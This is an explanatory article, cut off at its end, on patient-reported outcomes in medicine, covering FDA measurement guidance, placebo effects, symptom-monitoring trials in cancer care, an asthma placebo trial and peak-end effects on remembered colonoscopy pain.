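# Patient-Reported Outcomes and Subjective Endpoints as Optimization Targets in Medicine

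## What patient-reported outcomes are, and the ways a score can improve

A patient-reported outcome is a measure of health that comes directly from the patient, with no one else interpreting the answer. Pain ratings, depression questionnaires and quality-of-life surveys qualify, but a blood pressure reading or a doctor's impression of how depressed someone looks does not. Doctors use these measures to follow a single person's treatment, drug companies use them to show that a product works, and health services use them to compare clinics.

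The questions are short. On a numeric rating scale, patients rate their pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable), typically for the worst pain of the past 24 hours. On the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, they report how often over the past two weeks they have had problems such as little interest or pleasure in doing things, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points). The QLQ-C30, a 30-item questionnaire for people with cancer, includes a rating of overall quality of life during the past week, from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). Rating quality of life takes more judgment than rating a day's worst pain, because patients have to decide what to include, weigh the parts against each other and turn the result into a number.

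Medicine relies on patients' own reports because some complaints can't be measured any other way. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage. By that definition, an X-ray can show a fracture but not the pain it causes, and a patient with a normal scan can still be in pain.

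Clinicians' judgement, the obvious substitute for patients' own reports, tends to understate symptoms. Research cited in *Feasibility of implementing a text-based symptom-monitoring program* found that care providers underestimate moderate and severe symptoms more often than they overestimate them. *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy* similarly describes clinicians recording fewer and milder symptoms than patients report. Both papers concern cancer care, where pain is one symptom among many, so they do not establish how much doctors misjudge pain elsewhere.

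### What the FDA asks of a measure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its current guidance on choosing a patient-reported measure is *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), finalized in October of that year. The guidance is not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law, but it still has to persuade the FDA.

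The FDA counts any positive effect on how a person "feels, functions, or survives" as clinical benefit, so feeling better is a benefit in its own right. For pain, itch or shortness of breath, which no one else can observe, it regards the patient's own report as probably the best kind of measure. It discourages proxy reports, in which a parent or carer answers as if they were the patient. Because children aged two and under cannot rate their pain reliably, the FDA suggests that an observer record their visible pain behaviour. The company must then describe its result as a measure of behaviour.

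A measure must also be "fit for purpose". The company states what it wants to measure, in which patients and in what kind of trial, and then supplies evidence that the score can bear that reading. A questionnaire that passes for adults with arthritis may fail for teenagers with migraine. The FDA describes eight parts that such a case may need:

- a reason for asking the patient and not an observer or clinician;
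- coverage of everything important in the thing measured;
- proper administration;
- patients who understand the questions as the designers meant them, which researchers usually check by interviewing people about how they arrived at their answers;
- a defensible method of scoring;
- scores that do not depend too heavily on anything other than the thing measured;
- scores that do not depend too heavily on random error, so that a patient whose health is stable gets much the same result twice;
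- a link between the score and some aspect of health that patients care about.

The requirement about outside influences is the most relevant to whether a better score means a better life. The FDA lists expectation among those influences. Patients who know they are taking the experimental drug, or who have been in a trial long enough to think they should be improving, may answer according to how they believe they should feel. The agency prefers trials in which neither patients nor staff know who is receiving which treatment. Where that is not feasible, it wants evidence that expectation will not unduly affect the result.

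The FDA also distinguishes a score from an endpoint. An endpoint is the result by which investigators judge a trial or programme, and the primary endpoint is the one that decides success. For example, a single pain rating is a score, while the average of a patient's daily ratings over the week before the twelve-week visit could be an endpoint. The FDA's guidance on choosing a questionnaire is final. Its companion guidance on constructing endpoints from the scores, issued as a draft in April 2023, was still a draft in April 2026, according to *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development*, by three FDA officials (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026).

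### Four routes from 7 to 4

Suppose a woman with a broken wrist rates her pain at 7, and a few weeks later at 4. The clinic's records show a three-point improvement, which has at least four possible explanations: a change in her condition, her experience, her report, or the sample of answers the clinic collected.

Her condition may have improved. The bone has healed and the swelling has gone down, so her wrist hurts less. An X-ray would confirm the healing.

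Or her experience of the fracture has changed, though the fracture itself is much the same. An injection that numbs the nerve would do this. A few nights of proper sleep might too, or a nurse's explanation that a twinge does not mean the bone is slipping. This can be a real benefit, because pain is defined as an experience, and less of that experience is less pain, whatever the state of the bone. But a wrist that stops hurting before it has healed is easy to overload, and a treatment that changes only the experience leaves the underlying disease untreated.

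In the third story she hurts as much as before but gives a lower number. She may like the nurse and not want to disappoint her, or she may have noticed that a 7 brings another half hour of questions. She may also have passed a kidney stone in the meantime and revised her idea of what a 10 is. This is an example of response shift, which *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) describes as a change in the standards, priorities or concepts by which a person rates their own health. The lower score can harm her, since a doctor who reads the 4 may cut back a treatment that she still needs.

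In the last story, suppose the clinic asks her to rate her pain every evening on her phone and records the weekly average. Her true ratings for the week are 10, 10, 9, 8, 4, 4 and 4, which average 7. On the four worst evenings she is in too much pain to bother answering, so the clinic receives only the three 4s and records an average of 4. The score has improved by three points, although her wrist, her pain and her way of using the scale are unchanged. The same thing happens across a clinic or a trial when the worst-off patients stop answering and the average pain score falls.

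Some explanations for a better score are easier to check than others. An X-ray can show whether the bone has healed, and a count of missing answers at least shows that the sample has shrunk. But the score is the same 4 whether the patient's experience has changed or only the way she reports it. Only she can tell which, and she may struggle if she no longer remembers what her 7 felt like. Researchers have to infer the difference from other evidence, such as whether she uses the hand more, or from the design of the study. More than one explanation can also apply at once. For example, after a kind nurse reassures her, a patient may hurt somewhat less and also feel somewhat more obliged to say so.

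### Placebo and blinding

In drug trials, the placebo response is all the improvement that patients show on an inert treatment, including natural recovery and chance. The placebo effect is the part of that response that comes from receiving the treatment and expecting it to work. Suppose the pain scores of people with broken wrists fall from 7 to 4 on a sugar pill, and those of similar people given no pill fall from 7 to 5. The placebo response is three points, but two of those would have come anyway, so the placebo effect is one point. Even that point could reflect a change in what patients feel or in how they report it.

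Blinding, which the FDA calls masking, means keeping patients, staff or raters from knowing who received which treatment. Hope and politeness can still raise scores, but blinding makes them affect both groups equally, so the difference between the groups' averages reflects the drug. Blinding protects less against missing answers, because a drug with unpleasant side effects can make people drop out of one group faster than the other even when nobody knows who received it.

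### A score as information and a score as a target

The same questionnaire can provide information for deciding what to do next for a patient, or it can set a target, when someone's success depends on the score itself. A nurse who calls a patient after seeing a pain score of 7 is using the score as information. A clinic that earns a bonus for a lower average score also has a reason to call, but it has a reason to ask about pain an hour after a painkiller instead of an hour before, or to stop surveying patients who have moved to a hospice, as well. Such practices can spread without anyone cheating if managers keep what improves the average and drop what doesn't.

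Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once it becomes a target. A score-optimizing system is any institution or algorithm that changes its conduct to improve a measured score, such as the clinic with the bonus. A learning algorithm's target is its reward, the number engineers train it to maximize. A program that chooses painkiller doses might receive a reward of 3 when a patient's pain rating falls from 7 to 4. It receives the same reward whether the bone healed, the pain eased, the patient was being polite or the bad evenings went unrecorded.

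### Symptom reports in cancer care

Some of the best evidence on scores as information comes from the American oncologist Ethan Basch's studies of cancer patients who report their symptoms between appointments. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) note that clinicians miss up to half of the symptoms of people in treatment for advanced cancer. Between 2007 and 2011, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, they randomly assigned 766 patients who were starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). One group reported 12 common symptoms through a website, at visits and between them. When a symptom was severe or getting worse, the system emailed the patient's nurse. The other group had usual care, in which patients raised symptoms at appointments or telephoned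 the office.

The primary endpoint was the change in quality of life after six months. Quality of life improved in 34% of the monitored patients and 18% of the others, according to the review *Remote Oncology Care*, and fewer monitored patients went to an emergency department (34% against 41%). The survival result drew more attention. By June 2016, when 517 of the patients had died, median survival was 31.2 months with monitoring and 26.0 months without. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), meaning that the death rate over time was 17% lower with monitoring.

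The investigators verified deaths in a national register, so polite answers and missing questionnaires cannot explain a gap in survival. Basch and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. Nurses responded to 77% of the alerts with a definite action, such as telephone advice, a supportive drug, a changed chemotherapy dose or a referral. Monitored patients also stayed on chemotherapy longer, for an average of 8.2 months against 6.3. The survival result has limitations. The team had not planned the survival analysis in the trial's protocol, although it decided on the analysis before examining the data. All the patients came from one specialist hospital, and the confidence interval only narrowly excluded no effect.

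PRO-TECT was the larger test, with survival as its primary endpoint from the start. The investigators randomly assigned 52 community oncology practices in 26 states, so that all participating patients at a practice had the same kind of care. *Electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life*, from UNC Lineberger, the cancer centre where Basch works, puts 593 patients in the monitoring group and 598 in usual care. Those in the monitoring group answered a weekly survey online or by automated telephone call. *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* describes the survey's pain questions, which covered how often pain came, how bad it was and how much it interfered with life. The weekly answers were meant to guide the nurses, while the QLQ-C30, a separate quality-of-life questionnaire given at the start and at intervals over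 the following year, provided an endpoint.

*Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) reported that monitoring made no difference to survival in PRO-TECT, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 and a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.17. The lower end of that interval is the New York trial's central estimate, so the new data are only just compatible with an effect of the original size. PRO-TECT's result deserves more weight because the trial was bigger, it ran in ordinary practices and its investigators had named survival as an outcome in advance. Monitoring may still have prolonged life under the treatments and staffing of one New York hospital a decade earlier, but the 2017 figures no longer justify promising patients extra months.

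Other benefits held up. Monitored patients made an average of 1.02 emergency visits in the first year, compared with 1.30 under usual care. Their reported physical function took a median of 12.6 months to deteriorate, compared with 8.5, and their quality of life 15.6 months, compared with 12.2. The emergency-visit result is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's rating, whereas patients answering the questionnaires knew whether they were also filling in a weekly survey. Still, the design didn't reward nurses for low symptom scores, and patients who reported a bad week could expect help.

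A German trial shows how much patients' answers can depend on knowing which group they are in. Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, compared weekly monitoring and telephone follow-up with usual care in 909 women. After six months, the monitored women reported 5.4 points less fatigue than the control group, and the investigators took 3.3 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients. But the trial was unblinded, and the women filled in their first questionnaire after random assignment. At that point, before monitoring had begun, the monitored group already reported less fatigue than the control group (57.6 against 60.2, where higher is worse), as well as less pain, less nausea and fewer financial difficulties. Of the 15 scales, 12 differed significantly, all in the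 monitored group's favor.

Chance could produce such a pattern, since people who are tired also tend to report other troubles, but it is unlikely. Missing answers are a poor explanation at this stage, because about 94% of each group responded. The remaining possible explanations are that some women felt better knowing that someone would be watching over them, or answered more positively, or were disappointed to be in the control group and answered more negatively. The 5.4-point difference remained after the investigators adjusted for the initial gap in fatigue, but that adjustment cannot remove an influence that continues to affect the answers in later months.

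By six months, missing answers had become a problem, with 89% of questionnaires returned in the monitored group and 74% in the control group. The trial understates the benefit if the women in the control group who stopped responding were the sickest, and exaggerates it if they were the healthiest. Karsten and colleagues reran the analysis under several assumptions about the missing data, and the difference in fatigue persisted. Insurance claims, available for a quarter of patients, also provide some support. Targeted Oncology's *Alert-Based ePRO Monitoring Reduces Fatigue in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that the rate of emergency visits over a year among these patients was 24% lower with monitoring.

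Trials can reduce the influence of patients knowing their group by giving the control group something too. Deutsch, Volmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration*, with women in treatment for early breast cancer. Both groups had the same app, with a treatment plan, advice and scheduled questionnaires, but only one had weekly screening that could alert the care team. Among the 487 patients analyzed, the group with alerts reported 3.9 points less fatigue and 2.1 points less anxiety. Both differences fell below the trial's 5-point threshold for importance, and pain intensity barely differed. The drop from 5.4 points in the metastatic trial to 3.9 here is consistent with some of the earlier result coming from patients knowing their group, but it doesn't measure how much, because these patients were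 less ill and answered a different questionnaire.

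## An asthma trial in which placebo relieved symptoms but did not open the airways

Asthma suits the study of placebos because researchers can compare how patients say they feel with a measurement of how well they breathe. The disease narrows the airways, which makes it hard to push air out. Patients blow into a spirometer, which measures the volume of air they can force out in one second, known as FEV1. Narrower airways lower FEV1. Albuterol, an inhaled drug, widens the airways within minutes.

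Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, compared albuterol with two placebos and with no treatment. Patients reported about as much relief from the placebos as from albuterol, but the placebos improved lung function, measured by spirometry, no more than no treatment did.

### Twelve visits under four conditions

Between January 2007 and December 2008 the team screened 79 people and enrolled 46 with mild-to-moderate asthma, of whom 39 finished. Their FEV1 averaged 2.1 litres at the start, about two-thirds of the predicted value. In a preliminary test, albuterol had raised every patient's FEV1 by at least 12%, so the team knew the drug worked on all of them.

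Each patient made 12 visits, three to seven days apart, after going without short-acting inhalers for at least eight hours and long-acting ones for at least 24. Each block of four visits covered four conditions in random order: an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture with a needle that retracts instead of piercing the skin, and breathing tests with no treatment. In this crossover design, every patient goes through every condition, so the results cannot differ merely because one group was sicker or rated its symptoms more generously.

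Staff measured FEV1 before treatment and then every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and the team multiplied each rating by ten to give a percentage. Patients also said whether they thought the treatment was genuine.

| Condition | Average rise in FEV1 | Visits with a rise of 12% or more | Improvement patients reported | Patients who thought it genuine |
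|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 77% | 50% | 73% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 18% | 21% | not applicable |

Patients guessed that the placebo inhaler was genuine about as often as they did for the real one, so there is little sign of functional unblinding, in which a drug's noticeable effects reveal that it is not a placebo. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* reports that the FEV1 result was contrary to the team's initial hypothesis, which makes it hard to attribute the result to what the investigators hoped to find.

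### What each score would reward

Suppose a clinic's software chooses one of the four conditions for each visit and learns from the relief patients report. It would soon stop choosing no treatment, which scores 21 when the others score 45 or more. It would have trouble ranking the other three, because albuterol's five-point lead over the placebo inhaler was small enough to be chance (p = 0.12), and a run of lucky visits could put any of them on top. If the clinic also counted costs, the software would choose the cheapest of the three.

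Of the 29-point difference between albuterol and no treatment, 24 points came from giving patients something that looked like a treatment, and the drug added only five. A clinic that cared only about this score would gain more by making its treatments look convincing than by improving what is in them. That strategy may have a limit, since sham acupuncture convinced more patients than the placebo inhaler did but brought no more relief.

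If the software were rewarded for raising FEV1, it would choose albuterol. The reward would not favor a placebo over no treatment, or further help for a patient whose chest still felt tight after her FEV1 had gone up. A clinic could also inflate this score, because FEV1 depends on how hard the patient blows and a weak first attempt makes the later improvement look bigger.

Albuterol came first or joint first on both measures, so neither reward penalizes the software for choosing it. But only FEV1 strongly rewards choosing the drug over a placebo.

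### Why the trial needed visits without treatment

FEV1 rose by 7.5% after the placebo inhaler and by 7.1% on visits without treatment, which rules out a small placebo effect on the airways as the explanation. If the trial had compared only the two inhalers, the rise after placebo might have been mistaken for one. Airways widen and narrow over a day, and people who arrive at a bad moment tend to return towards their usual state. The way the team measured FEV1 may also have contributed, because if "maximum" FEV1 in the paper means the best of the later readings, chance alone would tend to put it above a single reading at the start.

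Reported improvement needs the same correction. Patients reported 45% improvement with the dummy inhaler and 21% with no treatment, which leaves a placebo effect of 24 percentage points. Some of the 21% probably comes from the scale, which could not record worsening. If a patient's breathing improves by two points at one visit and worsens by two at another, the scale records 2 and 0, giving an average improvement of 1 when the true average is 0.

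Claims about placebos were much larger before researchers corrected for patients who would have recovered anyway. In 1955 the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher estimated that placebos relieve 35% of patients. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001) point out in *Is the Placebo Powerless?* that most such estimates simply compared patients on placebo with their own earlier condition.

The comparison with no treatment has its own weakness because it cannot be blinded. Patients who get nothing know it, which may affect their answers, as it seems to have done in the German trial of symptom monitoring. Ted Kaptchuk, one of the asthma trial's investigators, acknowledged this problem together with a prominent sceptic of placebo effects in Hróbjartsson, Kaptchuk and Miller (2011), *Placebo effect studies are susceptible to response bias*. They still considered this comparison the best design available.

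### Whether relief alone counts as a benefit

Daniel Moerman, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan–Dearborn, wrote an editorial that accompanied the trial. In passages quoted in MDedge's *Asthma Patients’ Perceptions Contradict Objective Treatment Responses*, he argues that patients had sought care "because they were wheezing and felt suffocated", and that nobody goes to a doctor about a low FEV1. He thought the outcomes patients prefer should outrank the physician's judgement for any condition defined by its symptoms, including migraine, back pain, depression and asthma.

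The surgeon David Gorski replied on the website Science-Based Medicine that asthma does not belong on such a list. A patient who feels well with narrowed airways has less breathing capacity in reserve if they narrow further. Gorski also said that asthma kills about 250,000 people a year worldwide, and cited evidence that early treatment can prevent lasting changes in the airways. That evidence is less relevant to albuterol, which opens the airways for a few hours without treating the inflammation, than to the preventive medicines that a patient who feels fine might stop taking.

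Wechsler and colleagues took a position closer to Gorski's. They advised doctors to rely more on objective outcomes in asthma, though they granted that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients than FEV1 does. They also noted that some patients, the kind Gorski's argument is about, don't realize how obstructed their breathing is until a drug relieves it.

The FDA's definition of clinical benefit includes both how a person feels and whether they survive, so symptom relief and danger to life both count. Moerman's argument is stronger for migraine than for asthma, because a migraine patient who feels better is not usually ignoring a threat to life. Gorski's warning about delay remains a prediction, because patients in the trial had no opportunity to put off treatment. They had fairly mild disease, and their visits lasted about two hours with staff close by.

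### Placebo effects in other trials

The gap between what patients report and what others can measure also appears in many other conditions. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche pooled 114 trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or no treatment. To combine different scales, they expressed results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores spread around the average. In trials that measured outcomes on a scale, placebos improved subjective outcomes by 0.36 standard deviations and objective ones by 0.12, though the objective result was compatible with no effect. In 27 pain trials, placebos reduced reported pain by 6.5 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, or about two-thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

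The same two researchers later extended the analysis to 202 trials in Cochrane's *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*. The benefit of placebo was 0.26 standard deviations on patient-reported outcomes and 0.13 on observer-reported ones. For asthma it was 0.35, but they called that estimate very uncertain because the trials were at high risk of bias.

In the Boston trial, the placebo inhaler increased reported relief by 1.07 standard deviations, about four times the Cochrane average. Cochrane found larger effects in small trials, trials designed to study placebos, and trials of physical placebos such as sham acupuncture. The Boston trial was all three, so a clinic that handed out dummy inhalers would probably see an effect smaller than 24 points.

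Other asthma research also suggests that placebo can relieve symptoms without improving airflow. Wechsler and colleagues describe an earlier trial in 610 patients, some of whom heard an especially hopeful account of their treatment. Among those on placebo, the hopeful account improved patient-reported outcomes but did not change objective measures. Some older studies found that strong suggestion changed FEV1, but most had no untreated group, and the two that had one found no placebo effect.

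A small average effect can still matter if the real treatments are not much better. Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2013), in *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?*, reanalysed the trials in the Cochrane review to compare the advantage of placebo over nothing with the advantage of treatment over placebo. They found no significant difference on subjective outcomes with graded scores. On objective ones, the treatments' advantage was larger, though only at borderline significance. This partly supports Moerman, since in many trials the ritual contributed about as much to patients' ratings as the active ingredient did. We can learn little from it about the best medicines, because doctors no longer test those against placebo.

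Moerman's position may not require lying to patients, though it seems to. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, reviewed 60 trials, with 4,648 participants, in which people knew that their pill or spray was inert. These open-label placebos improved self-reported outcomes by 0.39 standard deviations. The estimated improvement in objective outcomes was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.29, so a modest benefit or a slight harm remains possible. Among patients with a diagnosed illness, the overall effect was 0.47, but nearly all of their outcomes were self-reports.

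Telling participants that a pill is a placebo does not remove the pressure to give a hopeful answer. In most of these trials, the staff also told participants that placebo effects are powerful. The benefit was 0.38 in those trials and 0.11 in the others, although the second group had only eight comparisons, so the difference could be chance. The encouragement could have made participants feel better or made it clear which answer the staff hoped for.

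### Changed experience or changed report

Wechsler and colleagues thought it unlikely that their patients were just being polite. They argued that patients who wanted to please the investigators should have reported no improvement without treatment, yet these patients reported some. The argument is weak because if patients tried to please by reporting relief after a treatment and none without one, their politeness would produce the gap that the trial found. The team also writes, when discussing the scale, that patients overwhelmingly reported no improvement on the untreated visits.

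Pooling more trials of the same kind doesn't show whether patients felt better or only reported feeling better. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, found that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefit by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. But in ten of their 12 trials, the calculation reduces to a comparison between placebo and no treatment, which other researchers use to measure the placebo effect. Researchers therefore interpret the same difference as either bias or benefit, and its size cannot show which interpretation is right.

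The Boston trial is hard to interpret partly because nobody recorded how bad patients felt before each treatment. In a letter to the journal, *Placebo and Other Interventions in Asthma*, Rolla, Bucca and colleagues (2011) suggested that people with mild obstruction, resting in a hospital for two hours, probably had no symptoms for albuterol to relieve. If so, the trial did not give the drug a fair chance to outperform the placebos. The objection also weakens the evidence for the placebos, because patients with almost no symptoms could not have felt them improve by 45%, and much of that figure would reflect how they answered rather than how they felt.

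Breathing can become easier for a physical reason that FEV1 doesn't detect. *Is nebulized saline a placebo in COPD?* (Khan and O'Driscoll, 2004) tested a mist of salt water in 40 people in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Half received it through an efficient device and half through an inefficient one that served as the placebo. Breathlessness improved by 23% in the first group and 4% in the second, with no significant change in FEV1 in either. The salt water probably loosened mucus, which a sham needle doesn't do, since 65% of the first group found mucus easier to cough up, against 5% of the second.

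The evidence that placebos change the experience itself is better for pain. Fendel and colleagues note that researchers have traced part of the effect of deceptive placebos to the body's own opioids, which would not be needed if people were only giving polite answers. Brain scans are harder to interpret. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, a study of 392 people, found that placebo treatment reduced reported pain without reducing activity in the brain patterns most closely tied to signals from injured or heated skin. It did reduce a pattern associated with how the brain evaluates pain, and it affected regions involved in motivation and value. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, which covers 603 participants, found reduced activity in some areas that handle incoming pain signals,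 including part of the thalamus. Both results suggest that placebos change more than the rating people give, though evaluating pain and choosing a rating may well involve some of the same regions.

A better asthma trial would ask patients to rate their breathlessness before and after each treatment, and would have someone not involved in the treatment collect the answers. It could also record what patients do, such as how far they choose to walk or how soon they ask for a real inhaler. Doctors have to take Gorski's warning more seriously the more genuine the relief is, because a patient who really feels better may not use her albuterol. A patient who was only being polite knows she is still short of breath and will use it once she gets home.

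## Colonoscopy and knee surgery: how memory and shifting standards change a rating

The asthma trial lacked ratings from before and after treatment, but such ratings have their own problems. A patient may misremember the experience she is rating, and she may use the scale differently the second time. Researchers have studied faulty memory in people having a colonoscopy and changing standards in people recovering from knee surgery.

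In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the rectum to the far end of the large bowel to look for cancer and other disease. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether a gentler ending would make patients remember the procedure more favorably. They enrolled 682 outpatients at a Canadian hospital in 1994 and 1995. Once the camera had reached its farthest point, staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to a standard or an extended procedure. In the extended version, the doctor let the tip rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff did not tell patients which version they were having, and stayed in position during the extra minutes to avoid revealing it.

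Every minute during the colonoscopy, patients moved a marker on a screen between "no pain" and "extreme pain", and a computer converted its position to a number from 0 to 10. After the sedatives had worn off, they marked the total discomfort of the procedure on a 10-centimetre line. The team then used billing records to see who had another colonoscopy over about the next five years.

| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
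|---|---|---|
| Average pain during the procedure | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Only the differences in final pain and remembered discomfort were statistically significant. Patients also ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu. It ranked worst for 14% of those who had the standard procedure and 8% of those who had the extended one.

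### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

The trial drew on what psychologists call the peak-end rule, in which people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last. In a related pattern called duration neglect, the length of the experience has little influence on the judgment.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) gives an example from an earlier experiment in which people read a stranger's discomfort ratings, supposedly recorded every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the peak and final ratings explains why, because it is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one.

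The same team then tested the pattern on people's own pain. Thirty-two students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. When the experimenter asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Most of them knew it had lasted longer. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The others split almost evenly.

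The rule fits the colonoscopy averages well. The average of the worst and final pain was 5.3 for the standard procedure and 4.85 for the extended one, a difference of 0.45, and remembered discomfort differed by 0.5. The fit is weaker for individual patients. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with a patient's average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with the final pain and only 0.10 with duration, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

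Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found much the same in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, which pooled 174 results from research on many kinds of experience. The peak and end together predicted later judgments about as well as the average of the whole experience did, while duration had almost no effect. There is therefore better evidence that people neglect duration than that the ending is especially important.

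One trial that changed the ending found no benefit. Elmberg, Ekström and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, gave half of 92 people two minutes of easier pedalling at the end of a cycling test. They were about a point less breathless than the control group when they stopped, but half an hour later the two groups remembered being about equally breathless (5.5 against 5.7 out of 10). The peak-end average predicts a difference of half a point, which the trial was too small to rule out. Still, after accounting for peak breathlessness, the final rating did not help predict what a person would remember.

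The timing of the question matters too. In the English *WASh multicentre randomised controlled trial* of a shorter bowel examination, 44% of participants reported no pain when staff asked immediately afterwards. In a survey the next day, 28% said they had felt no pain. About a quarter of participants didn't answer the second survey, but this could explain the whole drop only if nearly all of them had been free of pain. A clinic could therefore get a better score by asking patients before they go home.

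### Lived pain and remembered pain

One way to measure the total pain of a procedure is to multiply its average intensity by its length. This gives about 99 pain-minutes for the standard colonoscopy (3.7 × 26.8) and 97 for the extended one (3.5 × 27.6). By this measure, total pain was no higher in patients who had the extra minutes.

The extra minutes still added some pain. Three minutes at an intensity of 1.7 add about five pain-minutes for a patient whose procedure would otherwise have been over. Colonoscopies vary so much in length and pain that a trial of this size could easily miss an addition that small. The extra time had no diagnostic purpose, and the investigators added it to improve how patients remembered the procedure. This case is hard to place among the four routes to a better score, because the patient's bowel is the same and the procedure hurt at least as much, but she is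 honestly reporting what she remembers.

A clinic rewarded for low remembered discomfort would have little reason to work faster. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and the length made no significant difference to how patients judged them afterwards. It also didn't affect the judgments of the doctors and nurses in the room, so using staff ratings instead would not encourage speed. A clinic rewarded for fewer pain-minutes would hurry and stop as soon as it could, even at a painful moment. Better pain relief at the worst point would improve both scores.

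Kahneman and colleagues called their students' preference for the longer trial a mistake. They doubted that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would choose another 30 seconds of it over a dry towel. On this view, pain matters when it happens, so people are wrong to rely on a memory that leads them to choose more of it.

Redelmeier and colleagues argued that the memory still matters, because an unpleasant memory is itself unpleasant and because memories affect what patients decide next. The first reason has some force, since a colonoscopy lasts half an hour and the memory may last for years. But taken alone, it would also justify a drug that erased the memory and left the pain as it was. Sedation already comes close to this. *Efficacy and safety analysis of midazolam combined with dezocine sedation and analgesia* reported that 24 of 93 patients who had a colonoscopy under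 the two drugs had partial amnesia afterwards. The group's pain scores were very low, but a low score from someone who has forgotten part of a procedure is weak evidence that it didn't hurt.

The second reason is stronger, because screening can't help people who stay away. Among patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst experience on their list, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the mildest. If three dull minutes led more people to have a cancer found early, most patients would probably think them worthwhile.

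But the evidence that they do is thin. Return was the trial's main outcome, and the difference between 53% and 48% was well within the range of chance. It became significant only after the team adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one, and whether it found anything abnormal. The odds of returning were then 41% higher with the extended procedure (confidence interval 2% to 96%). The team had a reason to adjust, since the standard group included more people who had already had a colonoscopy (47% against 41%), and such people tend to come back. However, the team chose the three factors by checking which ones predicted return in the same data.

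The benefit also seemed confined to patients with at most one of those three reasons to return. Among them, 43% came back after the extended procedure and 32% after the standard one, or one extra return for every nine patients treated. There was no real difference among the rest. This makes sense, because people who need regular check-ups will have them however they remember the procedure, but a subgroup finding needs a second trial to confirm it. The investigators also did not know which patients needed another colonoscopy, so some of the extra returns may have had no medical value.

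Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that better attendance would benefit patients and save money, but argues that doctors should not extend a procedure in secret, because patients would want to be told about extra minutes of discomfort with no immediate medical purpose and can't refuse what they don't know is happening. He describes the return rates as significantly higher without mentioning that this depended on the adjustment, so the benefit is less certain than he suggests.

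Telling patients might spoil the effect, though nobody has shown that it would. Open-label placebos improve patients' ratings even though the patients know the pill is inert. A doctor could offer the choice by saying, "I can take this out now, or leave it still for two minutes, which some people find gives them a better memory of it." Armitage also notes that doctors could use the peak-end rule by relieving the worst pain, which doesn't require leaving the scope in longer.

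### Response shift and the then-test

A person's standards can also change between an experience and its rating. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the idea of response shift to research on organizational change in 1976. Education researchers coined the term in 1979 to explain the results of a course designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before, although they said in interviews that it had done them good. The researchers suspected that the participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic and were judging themselves by a stricter standard.

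Response shift has three forms:

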